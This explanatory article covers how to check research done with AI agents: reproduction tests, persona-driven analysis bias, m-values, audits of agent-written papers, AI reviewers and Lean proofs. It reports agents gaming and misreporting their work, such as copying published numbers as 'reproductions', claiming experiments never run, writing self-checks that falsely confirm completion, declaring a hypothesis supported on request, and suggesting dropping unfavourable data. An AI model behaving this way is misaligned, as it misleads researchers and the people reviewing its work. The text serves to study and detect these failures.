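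The evidence that ChatGPT made people worse at finding errors is also weaker than the gap between 1.70 and 0.74 suggests. The number of errors found varied widely among human-only teams, and those using the statistics program Stata found many more than everyone else. A few strong teams may account for much of the difference. Of the errors Brodeur and colleagues had known about beforehand, AI-assisted teams missed a share four percentage points higher than human-only teams did, and that difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval −5 to 14).

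Teams in every condition missed most of the known errors. The average team missed about 85% of them, and the regression implies that human-only teams missed about 78%. Reproducing a study's numbers is therefore weak evidence that its code is correct.

In the AI-led condition, people passed files to ChatGPT and ran its code, so it wasn't quite a test of AI working alone. They could not step in when they might have seen a problem. ChatGPT itself could run only Python, while the studies used Stata or R. Brodeur and colleagues regard 37% as a lower bound on what AI could do.

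The experiment also used only 12 studies, and the organisers had already reproduced the chosen results, so the 94% is not an estimate of how many published studies can be reproduced. Participants became coauthors of the paper however well they did, so they had little reason to keep searching for errors in the last few hours.

### What newer agents can reproduce

The ChatGPT versions in that experiment are now old. Researchers have since begun using coding agents, which run code, read the error messages and try again without a person passing files back and forth.

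In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two AI coding agents the data and code from 54 papers and had them try to reproduce 221 results. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced 93.4% of the results correctly, including every result for 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, reproduced 62.1% correctly, including every result for 35.8% of the papers. Much of the gap came from practical obstacles, such as missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code overcame these every time, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

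Earlier agents did much worse on similar tests. On the hardest version of CORE-Bench, which covers computer science and medicine as well as social science, the best agent scored 19% in 2024. The best later score that Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues cite is 51.1%, with Claude Opus 4.1.

So the 37% rate no longer reflects what AI can reproduce without human help. The tests used different papers and scored different things, so they can't give an exact measure of the improvement. Because they measured only reproduction, they also don't show whether a newer agent would help a person find coding errors.

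The 93.4% also comes from a favourable set of tasks. Apart from ten that were impossible because data or code was missing, the researchers kept only tasks whose results came out the same in three manual runs of the code. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests for using only papers whose results hold up, because such tests can't show whether an agent recognises a paper whose results don't hold up.

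The ten impossible tasks give some idea of this. The right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result from the files provided. How often the agents gave that answer depended on what else they had:

| Material given to the agent | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, with a prompt to choose results close to the published ones | 70% | 60% |

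When the agents went wrong, they tended to copy the missing number from the paper and present it as a reproduction. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues blame the prompt for lower scores from both agents. For Claude Code, they compare its 70% with the prompt to the 100% it scored without the paper. But Claude Code also had the paper when it received the prompt, so the fairer comparison is with its 63% in the second row, the row they use for Codex. On that comparison, the prompt may have lowered Codex's score, but the paper alone seems to account for Claude Code's drop. Ten tasks are too few to conclude much more.

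A researcher who uses an agent to check a result should therefore withhold the published numbers from it and compare its results with them afterwards. The researcher may also need to remove titles and authors' names. On the social science part of CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors' names. Without them, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

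Agents seem to succeed less often on papers not selected for reproducibility. Qazinform reports that SAI Labs had agents test claims from papers chosen for oral presentation at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. Some of the claims they didn't reproduce may be wrong, but the agents may also have failed to run experiments that were sound. A person has to find out why a reproduction failed before treating the failure as evidence against the paper.

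### Rebuilding a result from its description

Rerunning the original code repeats any mistakes in it. A stricter test is to write new code from the paper's description of the method and see whether the results match.

Kohler and colleagues had agents do this for their 48 papers. One AI system extracted the method from each paper, leaving out the results. The agents then received this description, the data and empty tables to fill in, but neither the paper nor its code. Depending on the agent, 75–91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the original. The weakest agent did only a little better than guessing "positive" every time, which would have been right for 68%. For the best agent, more than 80% of coefficients fell within 1.96 original standard errors of the original estimate, roughly its 95% confidence interval.

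Most of the papers' main findings therefore kept the same direction, but the exact numbers often changed. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found the same pattern with the 2014 study. Working from the methods alone, their two agents matched the sign and statistical significance of 69% and 78% of its 72 coefficients, but matched the exact published figures for about 1% or fewer. With the original code, the agents could match all the published figures.

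A mismatch can be the agent's fault or the paper's. In one example from Kohler and colleagues, the paper didn't say how the data coded political parties, and one agent took 100 to mean Democrats when the right code was 200. An AI system that traced the mismatches attributed the largest share to differences between papers and their code, often because the description was too vague. But when people audited 49 of these attributions, they confirmed only 33, so the ranking of causes is uncertain.

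Another agent guessed that Democrats were coded as 200 and got closer to the published result, which hid the gap in the paper. Agreement between the old and new code is good evidence that the original has no unusual mistake, but it doesn't show that the written method is complete.

A single attempt is also a weak basis for a judgment. Kohler and colleagues had two agents make three attempts each at 20 papers. When they compared the same coefficient across attempts by the same agent, the estimates differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in 25–32% of comparisons. A researcher who finds a mismatch should run the agent again before contacting the authors.

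### Many reasonable analyses of the same data

Even perfect code only carries out the analysis its author chose. Researchers must decide what to measure, whom to include, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. These choices are called *researcher degrees of freedom*.

In one project, 73 teams received the same survey data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams could measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving. They could look at support for pensions, health care, housing or help for the unemployed, and choose which countries and years to include.

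With six measures of support, three of immigration, two sets of countries, two sets of years and three sets of control variables, there are 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216 possible analyses. If immigration had no effect at all, on average about 11 of them would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. A researcher who ran all 216 and reported only one of the 11 would mislead readers, even though nothing was wrong with that analysis.

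A p-value can be misleading even when a researcher runs only one analysis. The researcher may have chosen that analysis after looking at the data, and might have chosen a different one if the data had looked different. The p-value doesn't account for this, a problem Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the *garden of forking paths*.

### Agents given opposing beliefs

AI agents make it easy to run many analyses and possible to observe the choices made in each, which human analysts rarely record in full. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used this to test whether a stated belief changes an agent's conclusions.

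Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was given one of two opposing personas, each a short paragraph describing a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none included an instruction to look for a particular result. In each of ten rounds, the agent fitted ten statistical models, using what it had seen in earlier rounds to decide what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 models to report.

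Twenty agents with each persona analysed each of four questions. On the immigration question, agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raised support for welfare, while those with the opposite persona tended to report that it lowered support. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced about 72% of it. Opposing personas also led to different results on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

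Miao and colleagues call the difference between human teams an ideological gap, but they classed a team as anti-immigration if it had expressed a strong belief in the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for welfare. Some of those teams may have expected that result without opposing immigration. The human teams' beliefs also weren't randomly assigned, so a similar gap among agents doesn't show that people and agents reached it in the same way.

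The evidence of cause and effect is stronger for the agents, because only their personas differed. In a further test, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among the survey's combinations of country and year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions, with an average gap of 0.008, by picking out chance patterns that suited their personas.

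The gap also remained when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined measure of support. Specifying the quantity doesn't remove the problem, because the agents can still choose the countries, the years and the control variables.

### Searching for analyses and choosing one to report

A stated belief can affect which analyses an agent tries (exploration) and which of them it reports (selection). Miao and colleagues separated these effects by tracking the gap between the personas over time.

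Suppose the average estimates of both groups are zero in round 1. By round 10, one group averages +0.004 and the other −0.004. Exploration has then produced a gap of 0.008. If the analyses they finally report average +0.010 and −0.010, the gap has grown to 0.020, and selection has added the other 0.012. (These numbers are invented.)

In the real experiment, the groups began with nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between them grew over the ten rounds and widened again when the agents chose what to report. The agents' notes on the immigration question suggest how this happened. After similar models had given small negative estimates, an agent with the anti-immigration persona took them as evidence for its view, while an agent with the pro-immigration persona attributed them to other differences between countries and decided to adjust for those next. That adjustment is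 standard and sensible, but making it only after an unwelcome result biases the search.

The two biases need different checks. If the agent has logged all 100 models, a person can detect biased selection by comparing the reported model with the other 99 to see whether it is unusual. This comparison does little to reveal biased exploration, because the other 99 may be biased in the same direction. To detect that, the person needs analyses from an agent that started with a different belief, or with none.

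### What a reviewer can see in the final report

The results above include only the 137 of 160 reports (86%) that passed a review by a different AI system. Reports from opposing personas passed at similar rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field also checked 40 of the reports for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Three people read each report without knowing that an AI had produced it. For 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three found no such error.

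Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing results came mostly from sound analyses. The reviews support this less strongly than the pass rates suggest. The human reviewers agreed with each other only modestly, and the AI review matched their majority verdict in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. If the AI passed 86% of these 40 reports, as it did overall, its verdicts would match the majority about 70% of the time even if the two were unrelated. So there is little evidence that the AI could identify which reports people would find sound.

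The reviewers also worked from summaries of each analysis, with about as much detail as a typical published paper, so they could not have found a coding mistake like the one with the 999,996s. But the reviews do show that a person or an AI who reads only the chosen analysis will usually find nothing to object to, because the evidence of selection is in the 99 analyses that the reader never sees.

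### When a stated belief made no difference

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested newer agents on the same immigration data and got a different result. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each. Telling the agents to take an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their average estimates or conclusions.

The newer models may be less open to this kind of influence, but the tasks also differed. Miao and colleagues made every agent reduce 100 models to one, which left a lot of room for selection. In the other experiment, the agents drew a conclusion from a set of estimates, using a rule such as requiring four of six to be negative and statistically significant. It won't be clear which difference matters more until somebody runs both designs with the same models.

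An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, then written the conclusion the researchers had asked for.

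A person can catch that failure by reading the estimates before the conclusion and applying the rule independently. This works only if the report contains all the estimates, which is a good reason to ask for them.

### How unusual is the reported analysis?

A reader who can't see which analyses a researcher tried can generate many reasonable ones and check where the reported result falls among them. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the *m-value* (short for "multiverse value"). It is the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data, drawn from a stated collection of possible analyses, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

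To estimate it, researchers have agents produce a sample of analyses, remove those with serious errors and count:

one-sided m = (analyses at least as extreme in the same direction) / (analyses sampled)

Suppose a paper reports a strong positive effect, and 6 of 200 sampled analyses give an effect at least as large. Then m is 6/200, or 0.03. Miao and colleagues normally use a two-sided version, which doubles the smaller tail, as many tests do with p-values. The same six analyses would then give 0.06, so it matters which version a paper reports.

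The estimate of 0.03 is also uncertain. Its standard error would be about 0.012 if the 200 analyses were independent, but analyses from the same agent run tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A p-value concerns how the result of the same analysis might vary with new data if there were no effect, while an m-value concerns how the result varies across different analyses of the same data. A small p-value is evidence of an effect, but a small m-value is a warning that most other analyses would have given a less extreme result. A result with a small p-value and a large m-value is statistically significant and typical of what other analyses would find.

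A small m-value doesn't show that the reported analysis is wrong. If only six of the 200 analyses had removed the 999,996s, those six could give the most extreme results and also be the only correct ones. The reported analysis can also be wrong when the m-value is large, since all the sampled analyses may share a flaw.

The m-value also depends on who or what generates the sample. Suppose 40 of the 200 analyses measure immigration by its flow, and the six extreme results all come from those 40. A different agent might use the flow in half its analyses. If the same share of them (15%) were extreme, there would be 15 extreme results in 200, and the one-sided m-value would be 0.075 instead of 0.03, even though the data and the published analysis were the same. In the real immigration data, analyses based on the flow did tend towards positive results, and agents with the pro-immigration persona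 used it more often.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues built their sample from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas. After review, 4,392 analyses remained, at a total cost of about $100. The researchers calculated two-sided m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been typical of the sample, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% did.

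Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. They may be right, but people may also analyse data differently from agents. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never used, and such models could produce extreme results even if nobody chose them for that reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need analyses that people had planned before seeing any results.

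Repeating the exercise with Codex, running GPT-5.4, gave similar m-values. The two samples agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses, but a method that never put m below 0.05 would have agreed with the original sample 86.5% of the time. The rankings were also close, with a correlation of 0.93, which is better evidence that the result doesn't depend on one company's model, though it doesn't show that a sample of human analyses would look the same.

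### Asking an assistant for a significant result

In the persona experiments, researchers introduced the bias on purpose. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises in ordinary work at Meta. Staff there use an AI assistant to analyse A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users.

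The assistant's designers took care to prevent wrong numbers. The language model decides which procedures to run, but ordinary, fixed code calculates every figure. A formal report can't be released unless each table and chart links to the analysis that produced it.

These safeguards don't control which correct number someone chooses to report. One user asked whether the new version's effect was statistically significant in any seven-day period. Another had found that removing a certain date would make a result significant, and asked the assistant to look for valid reasons to remove that date. In several sessions, the assistant itself suggested methods such as dropping days with unfavourable results.

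The first request is riskier than it may seem. If a new version has no effect, a four-week experiment still has about a 19% chance of showing a significant difference in at least one of its four separate weeks, assuming the weeks are independent. Searching all 22 possible seven-day periods raises the chance further. Such a search once took an analyst hours, but the assistant can do it in seconds.

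Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions included such requests, so their account doesn't show how common the problem is. Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across time periods or measures, and for data removed or experiments extended after someone has seen the results. The audit doesn't treat every search as misconduct, because someone looking for a fault in an experiment may need to examine it in many ways. But decisions to launch a product should depend on measures and a duration fixed beforehand.

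An auditor can make that distinction because the session record contains the user's questions as well as the answers. A finished report on the one significant week would contain correct figures, each linked to its source, but would omit the other 21 periods.

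## Checking papers and discoveries produced by AI agents

An AI agent that carries out a whole research project may get one instruction and then choose the data, write the code, run the experiments, decide which ones to repeat and write the paper. A reviewer usually receives only the paper, without a session record like the one at Meta.

A reviewer who doubts a human author's result can ask how the author got it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that this works poorly with agents, because an agent's explanation may not describe what it did. Mo therefore wants research software to record every step automatically, so that reviewers can consult the record instead.

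### What the paper leaves out

In 2025 Luo and colleagues looked for hidden failures in two research agents. According to Mo's summary of the study, they found four kinds: choosing favourable benchmarks (standard test sets), data leakage, misusing a metric, and selecting results after seeing them.

Suppose an agent's paper presents a new program for spotting diseased leaves in photographs. The paper reports that the program is right 92% of the time, compared with 90% for the best existing one. Any of the four failures could lie behind that figure:

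| Failure | What the paper reports | What the code and logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable benchmarks | The program wins on three collections of photographs | The agent tried eight collections, and the program lost on the other five |
| Data leakage | The agent tested the program on photographs it had set aside | Many of those photographs show the same plants as the training photographs |
| Misused metric | 92% of the labels are correct | 92% of the leaves are healthy, and the program labels every leaf healthy |
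| Selection after the fact | One run, with 92% correct | 20 runs, with 88% correct on average |

Choosing which run to report after seeing the scores can make a worse program look better. If the existing program scores 90% and a new one averages 88%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points from run to run, the best of 20 runs of the new program will average nearly 92% and will beat 90% about 97 times in 100.

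Luo and colleagues found that people could easily overlook these failures in the finished paper, and that detecting them required the logs and code. A careful reader might still catch the misused metric by asking how many of the leaves were healthy.

### An audit of 135 papers

A larger test, led from Carnegie Mellon University, did include the logs and code. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 purely computational projects covered quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials and scientific machine learning. Each scientist specified what their projects had to achieve to count as successful.

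Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects. They received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions their work had to meet. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times so they could review and improve their work. An AI judge then compared each paper with the agent's files.

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, only one included everything required, and none met all of the scientist's criteria for success. The 21 papers that passed the integrity check came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15), GPT-5.6 Sol (six) and Claude Opus 5.5 (four).

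The most common integrity defects were mismatches between a paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). Some defects were small. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. A reader could not have known about either discrepancy, but neither necessarily changes the conclusion.

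The grading was also strict, because a paper failed if it missed a single check. With about 18 integrity checks per paper, an agent that passed each one 90% of the time would produce a clean paper only about 15% of the time, if the checks were independent. If papers had needed to pass only 90% of the checks, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's papers would have passed on integrity, and four would have met the scientists' criteria for success. The same change would not have let through any more papers from the six weakest agents on integrity. The strict rule therefore explains part of the best agents' poor results, but not the results of the others.

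The agents had checked their own work, often badly. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 projects and found overly lenient checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to run four versions of a method at each of two settings, but its program for launching experiments included only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and copied the list of experiments from the first program. The check reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Somebody had to compare the results with the original plan to find the missing experiments.

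A long run was also not a sign of careful work. The slowest agent took a median of 19.5 hours per project, while the agent with the most clean papers took 1.3 hours. On average, an agent's work was no better on the projects where it spent more time.

### How far to trust the judge

The figure of 114 depends on the judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the agent with the best results. To test the judge, the researchers had scientists read AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent had written each one. The scientists made 41 criticisms of how the papers had pursued the proposed direction, and the judge's verdicts matched all of them. But the grading criteria covered only 75% of the criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the judge's verdicts matched 64% of those.

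This shows that the judge recognises many of the faults that scientists see. It doesn't show how often the judge fails good work, because the comparison started from criticisms. It is also weak evidence about integrity, since the scientists judged the papers, not the thousands of files behind them.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second judge, based on Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas the original judge had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Both ranked OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so the original ranking doesn't seem to come from an OpenAI model favouring its own company's agents. But the second judge would probably have failed fewer papers overall.

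### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers to see whether agents had made up the ones that contradicted the records. Of these, 211 were results rather than settings or other numbers, and 53 of the results lacked proper support. Six of the 53 had no source in the agent's files, while the other 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misplaced values of this kind.

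One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 (1 is perfect) for its new quantum method, but the value came from a run of the baseline method. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of one run as the average of three. These mistakes can mislead a reader as much as invented numbers, but they are easier to fix because the correct value may be in another file.

The files can't show why a number ended up in the wrong place. They also can't prove that an agent made up any of the six missing values, since it may have calculated the value and never saved it.

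#### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious check is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper, but a match may refer to something else. One paper stated that a method for quantum computers multiplied the number of CNOTs, a type of basic operation, by 1.57. A search for 1.57 finds a line recording that one step of a program took 1.57 seconds.

Such coincidences are common because the files contain so many numbers. When the researchers slightly changed the numbers from ten papers so that they were certainly wrong, a search still found 88% of them somewhere in the files. The search also found 87–95% of the numbers that people had judged unsupported.

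Alfaqeeh and colleagues instead wrote a program that traces a number's provenance by comparing the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the files:

score = (words in common) / √(words in the paper's sentence × words in either place)

Suppose the sentence has eight meaningful words, the label in the file has five, and they share three. Together they have ten different words, so the score is 3 / √(8 × 10), or about 0.34, which is above the program's minimum of 0.12. A label about the duration of a step would share no words with a sentence about CNOT operations, so it would score zero.

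The program also checks that a match isn't a coincidence. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, and the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The program tried ten nearby values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, and none matched an entry whose label fitted the sentence equally well, so it certified the number. In another paper, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a setting that the agent had chosen before the experiment, so the program did not certify it.

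#### What limited recall means

People judged 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified (92%) to be properly supported. But the program certified only about a third of the supported numbers (its recall). It often misses a number because the sentence contains several others or because the label in the file is too vague.

Suppose a paper contains 100 numerical results, of which 75 are supported. The program might certify 27 of the 100, 25 of them supported and two not. The remaining 73 would include 50 that are supported and 23 that are not, so a reviewer who treated all 73 as false would be wrong about most of them. The program is useful because it lets the reviewer set aside 27 results with reasonable confidence and spend the time on the others.

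A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Of the numbers kept for the final comparison, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were supported. A reviewer could therefore accept the numbers that both pass and start by checking the ones that both reject.

Checking only a paper's main results can give a different impression from checking all its numbers. The judge in *Into the Unknown* rated the integrity of Claude Opus 5.5's papers about as highly as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the tracing program certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge had only two or three checks per paper on where numbers came from, so one possible explanation is that Claude Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers more carefully than the rest. Alfaqeeh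 and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have not labelled enough of that agent's numbers to test it.

The human labels behind all these figures are fairly reliable. When the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the first labels, 15 stayed the same. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so the researchers may have slightly underestimated how often numbers were misplaced.

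### Judged by people who had worked on the same question

Research may be poor even if every number in the paper is traceable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) assessed the quality of an agent's research using what they call shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Members of the original teams then reviewed the agent's papers. The agent couldn't look up the answers because they were not yet public, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

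The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, and separate funds for experiments. It did all of the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

One of the questions was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables can handle. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The experiments and numbers were real, but a few failures can't rule out all the signals that the agent never tried.

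The other question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The reviewer found its choices of method bizarre and its writing so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

The agent's AI reviewers also pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers found. Its own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agent mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, although the criticisms called for different data or a new approach. It also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. Both papers were bad, so it is unknown whether the AI reviewers could also recognise a good one.

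Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments. In *Into the Unknown*, all 15 papers by the same model failed the integrity check. These results may not conflict, because the two studies looked for different things. A paper that claims ten repetitions when the agent ran nine fails the integrity check, but people looking for deception might reasonably ignore it. The tasks and the software around the model also differed.

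Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the projects with similar results, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused the failures. The study is good evidence that these agents could do the engineering and still fail at the research, but weak evidence of how often that happens.

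Blind peer review would keep reviewers from knowing who wrote a paper, but its decisions are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many papers and announcing only the ones that are accepted.

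### How many errors reviewers find

Peer review is also meant to catch mistakes. In tests with planted errors, AI reviewers have found a larger share than people have:

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Flags confirmed as real errors |
|---|---|---|
| People, in controlled trials | about 25–33% | – |
| Best AI system in Litvak's test | 71 of 100 | not measured |
| All of Litvak's AI systems together | 93 of 100 | not measured |
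| AI checker in *To Err Is Human* | 60% of 90 | 263 of 316 (83%) |

These figures don't show that AI reviewers are two or three times as good as people, because the papers and errors were different and human reviewers don't usually try to list every flaw. The best system's score of 71 also depends heavily on how difficult the errors were. Litvak found his first set too easy for the AI systems, so he made subtler ones, often by deleting text.

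The system that found 71 errors made 512 comments on the ten papers. If each error it found accounts for one comment, about 440 comments remain. Some of those probably concern real flaws that were in the papers from the start, and some are probably wrong, but nobody checked. At five minutes per comment, a person would need more than four hours to check each paper's comments. The same model with less reasoning made 704 comments and found only 66 errors.

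Combining systems helped because they missed different errors, but running the same model three times did not find more errors. The exact scores are uncertain because another language model matched comments to planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of the results.

*To Err Is Human* comes closer to measuring false alarms. Its checker, based on GPT-5, flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and the study's own authors confirmed 263. They may have been too willing to agree with their own checker. They also chose papers in which it had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so the share confirmed might differ in other papers.

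Together, the two rates give a rough idea of how many mistakes the papers contain. The checker flagged about 4.7 per paper across 2,500 papers. If 83% of those are real, that leaves about 3.9 per paper, and if the checker finds 60% of all mistakes, the true number is about 6.5. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has shown. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, such as a wrong symbol. The people considered 86 of the 263 potentially serious and the checker chose 76, but only 62 were on both lists. An editor who read only the flags that the checker marked as serious would therefore miss 24 that the people considered potentially serious.

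All of these reviewers, both human and AI, worked from the text of a paper. When an agent wrote the paper, someone still has to compare the text with the files.

### When the check is an experiment

Even complete files show only what a computer did. If an agent predicts that a drug will shrink a tumour, a reviewer can confirm that the agent ran the prediction as described, but finding out whether the drug works requires laboratory experiments.

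The difference matters even for the most successful scientific AI systems. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how other molecules attach to them. Mo cites a 2025 comparison of its predictions with 74 experimentally determined structures of a family of receptors that many medicines act on. The predictions captured the receptors' overall shape but often misplaced the attached molecule, whose position is what a drug designer most needs to know. Some predictions that AlphaFold had marked as highly confident also contained errors.

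Laboratories can test only a small share of AI systems' predictions, and which ones they test affects what the results show. Suppose a system proposes 100 compounds and a laboratory tests the system's ten highest-ranked. If seven work, that doesn't show that 70 of the 100 would. Testing a few compounds from further down the list would show whether higher-ranked compounds are more likely to work.

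In 2025, Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University used an experiment to check suggestions from Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses. The group had asked it for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and it suggested targeting several proteins that help control which genes are active. The group treated organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, with drugs that act on those proteins. Vorinostat, which doctors already use against a type of lymphoma, was one of the drugs that reduced the scarring.

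Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objected in *New Scientist* that the suggestion wasn't new, because researchers already knew that these drugs could counter fibrosis. His objection doesn't affect whether vorinostat reduces scarring in the organoids, and only a trial in patients can show whether the drug treats the disease.

The objection does affect how much credit the AI deserves. To judge that, someone has to search the earlier literature for the same idea and read what the researchers told the system in the prompt. If the idea was already in print, the AI may still have saved the group time by picking it out from thousands of papers, but the experiment would then be evidence that it can find good ideas rather than come up with new ones.

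## Checking mathematical proofs written by AI

People can check a mathematical proof without running an experiment, because the proof should contain or cite everything they need. Experts can read it, or someone can write it in a formal language so that a small program can check every step.

Experts who read a proof can also learn why the theorem is true and what else the method might solve. But reading is slow, and experts can miss mistakes, as they did for 11 years with an early proof of the four-colour theorem. Formal checking used to be even slower. The mathematician John D. Cook notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) that formal proofs were extremely tedious to write until very recently. AI systems now write many of them, often in a language called Lean.

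### From a sentence to a verdict

A very simple theorem shows the steps.

1. *The statement.* A mathematician writes, "The sum of two even numbers is even."
2. *The translation.* In Lean this becomes: for all natural numbers *a* and *b*, if Even(*a*) and Even(*b*), then Even(*a* + *b*).
3. *The definitions.* Lean's mathematical library defines Even(*n*) to mean that *n* = *r* + *r* for some *r*.
4. *The proof.* If *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, then *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*).
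5. *The verdict.* A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems it has already checked.

The kernel rejects any proof that contains a false step, so the reliability of the AI that wrote the proof doesn't matter. This gives proofs a large advantage over AI-made labels or summaries.

However, the kernel checks only the formal theorem, so a person has to check that the definitions are right. If someone had defined "even" as "divisible by four", Lean would still accept the theorem, because the sum of two multiples of four is a multiple of four.

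### A theorem that nobody meant

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example of a harder mistake to notice. This is a shortened version:

```
noncomputable def n : ℕ := sInf {k : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ k}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

The code defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number is itself plus zero. So *r*, which depends on *n*, doesn't exist either, and a careful reader would reject any theorem about it.

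Lean accepts the theorem because sInf, its function for the smallest member of a set, returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, so Lean would even accept a proof that *r* = 1. The kernel works correctly, but the formal theorem is about a number that the original definition doesn't provide.

An AI can also correct a bad proof while translating it into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their written proof factored the expression incorrectly as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the written proof was right.

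In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) call a formal proof *statement-faithful* if it establishes the same claim as the written proof, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the written proof's reasoning. A statement-faithful proof is enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, or reuse a step in it, needs an argument-faithful proof.

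### What people still have to check

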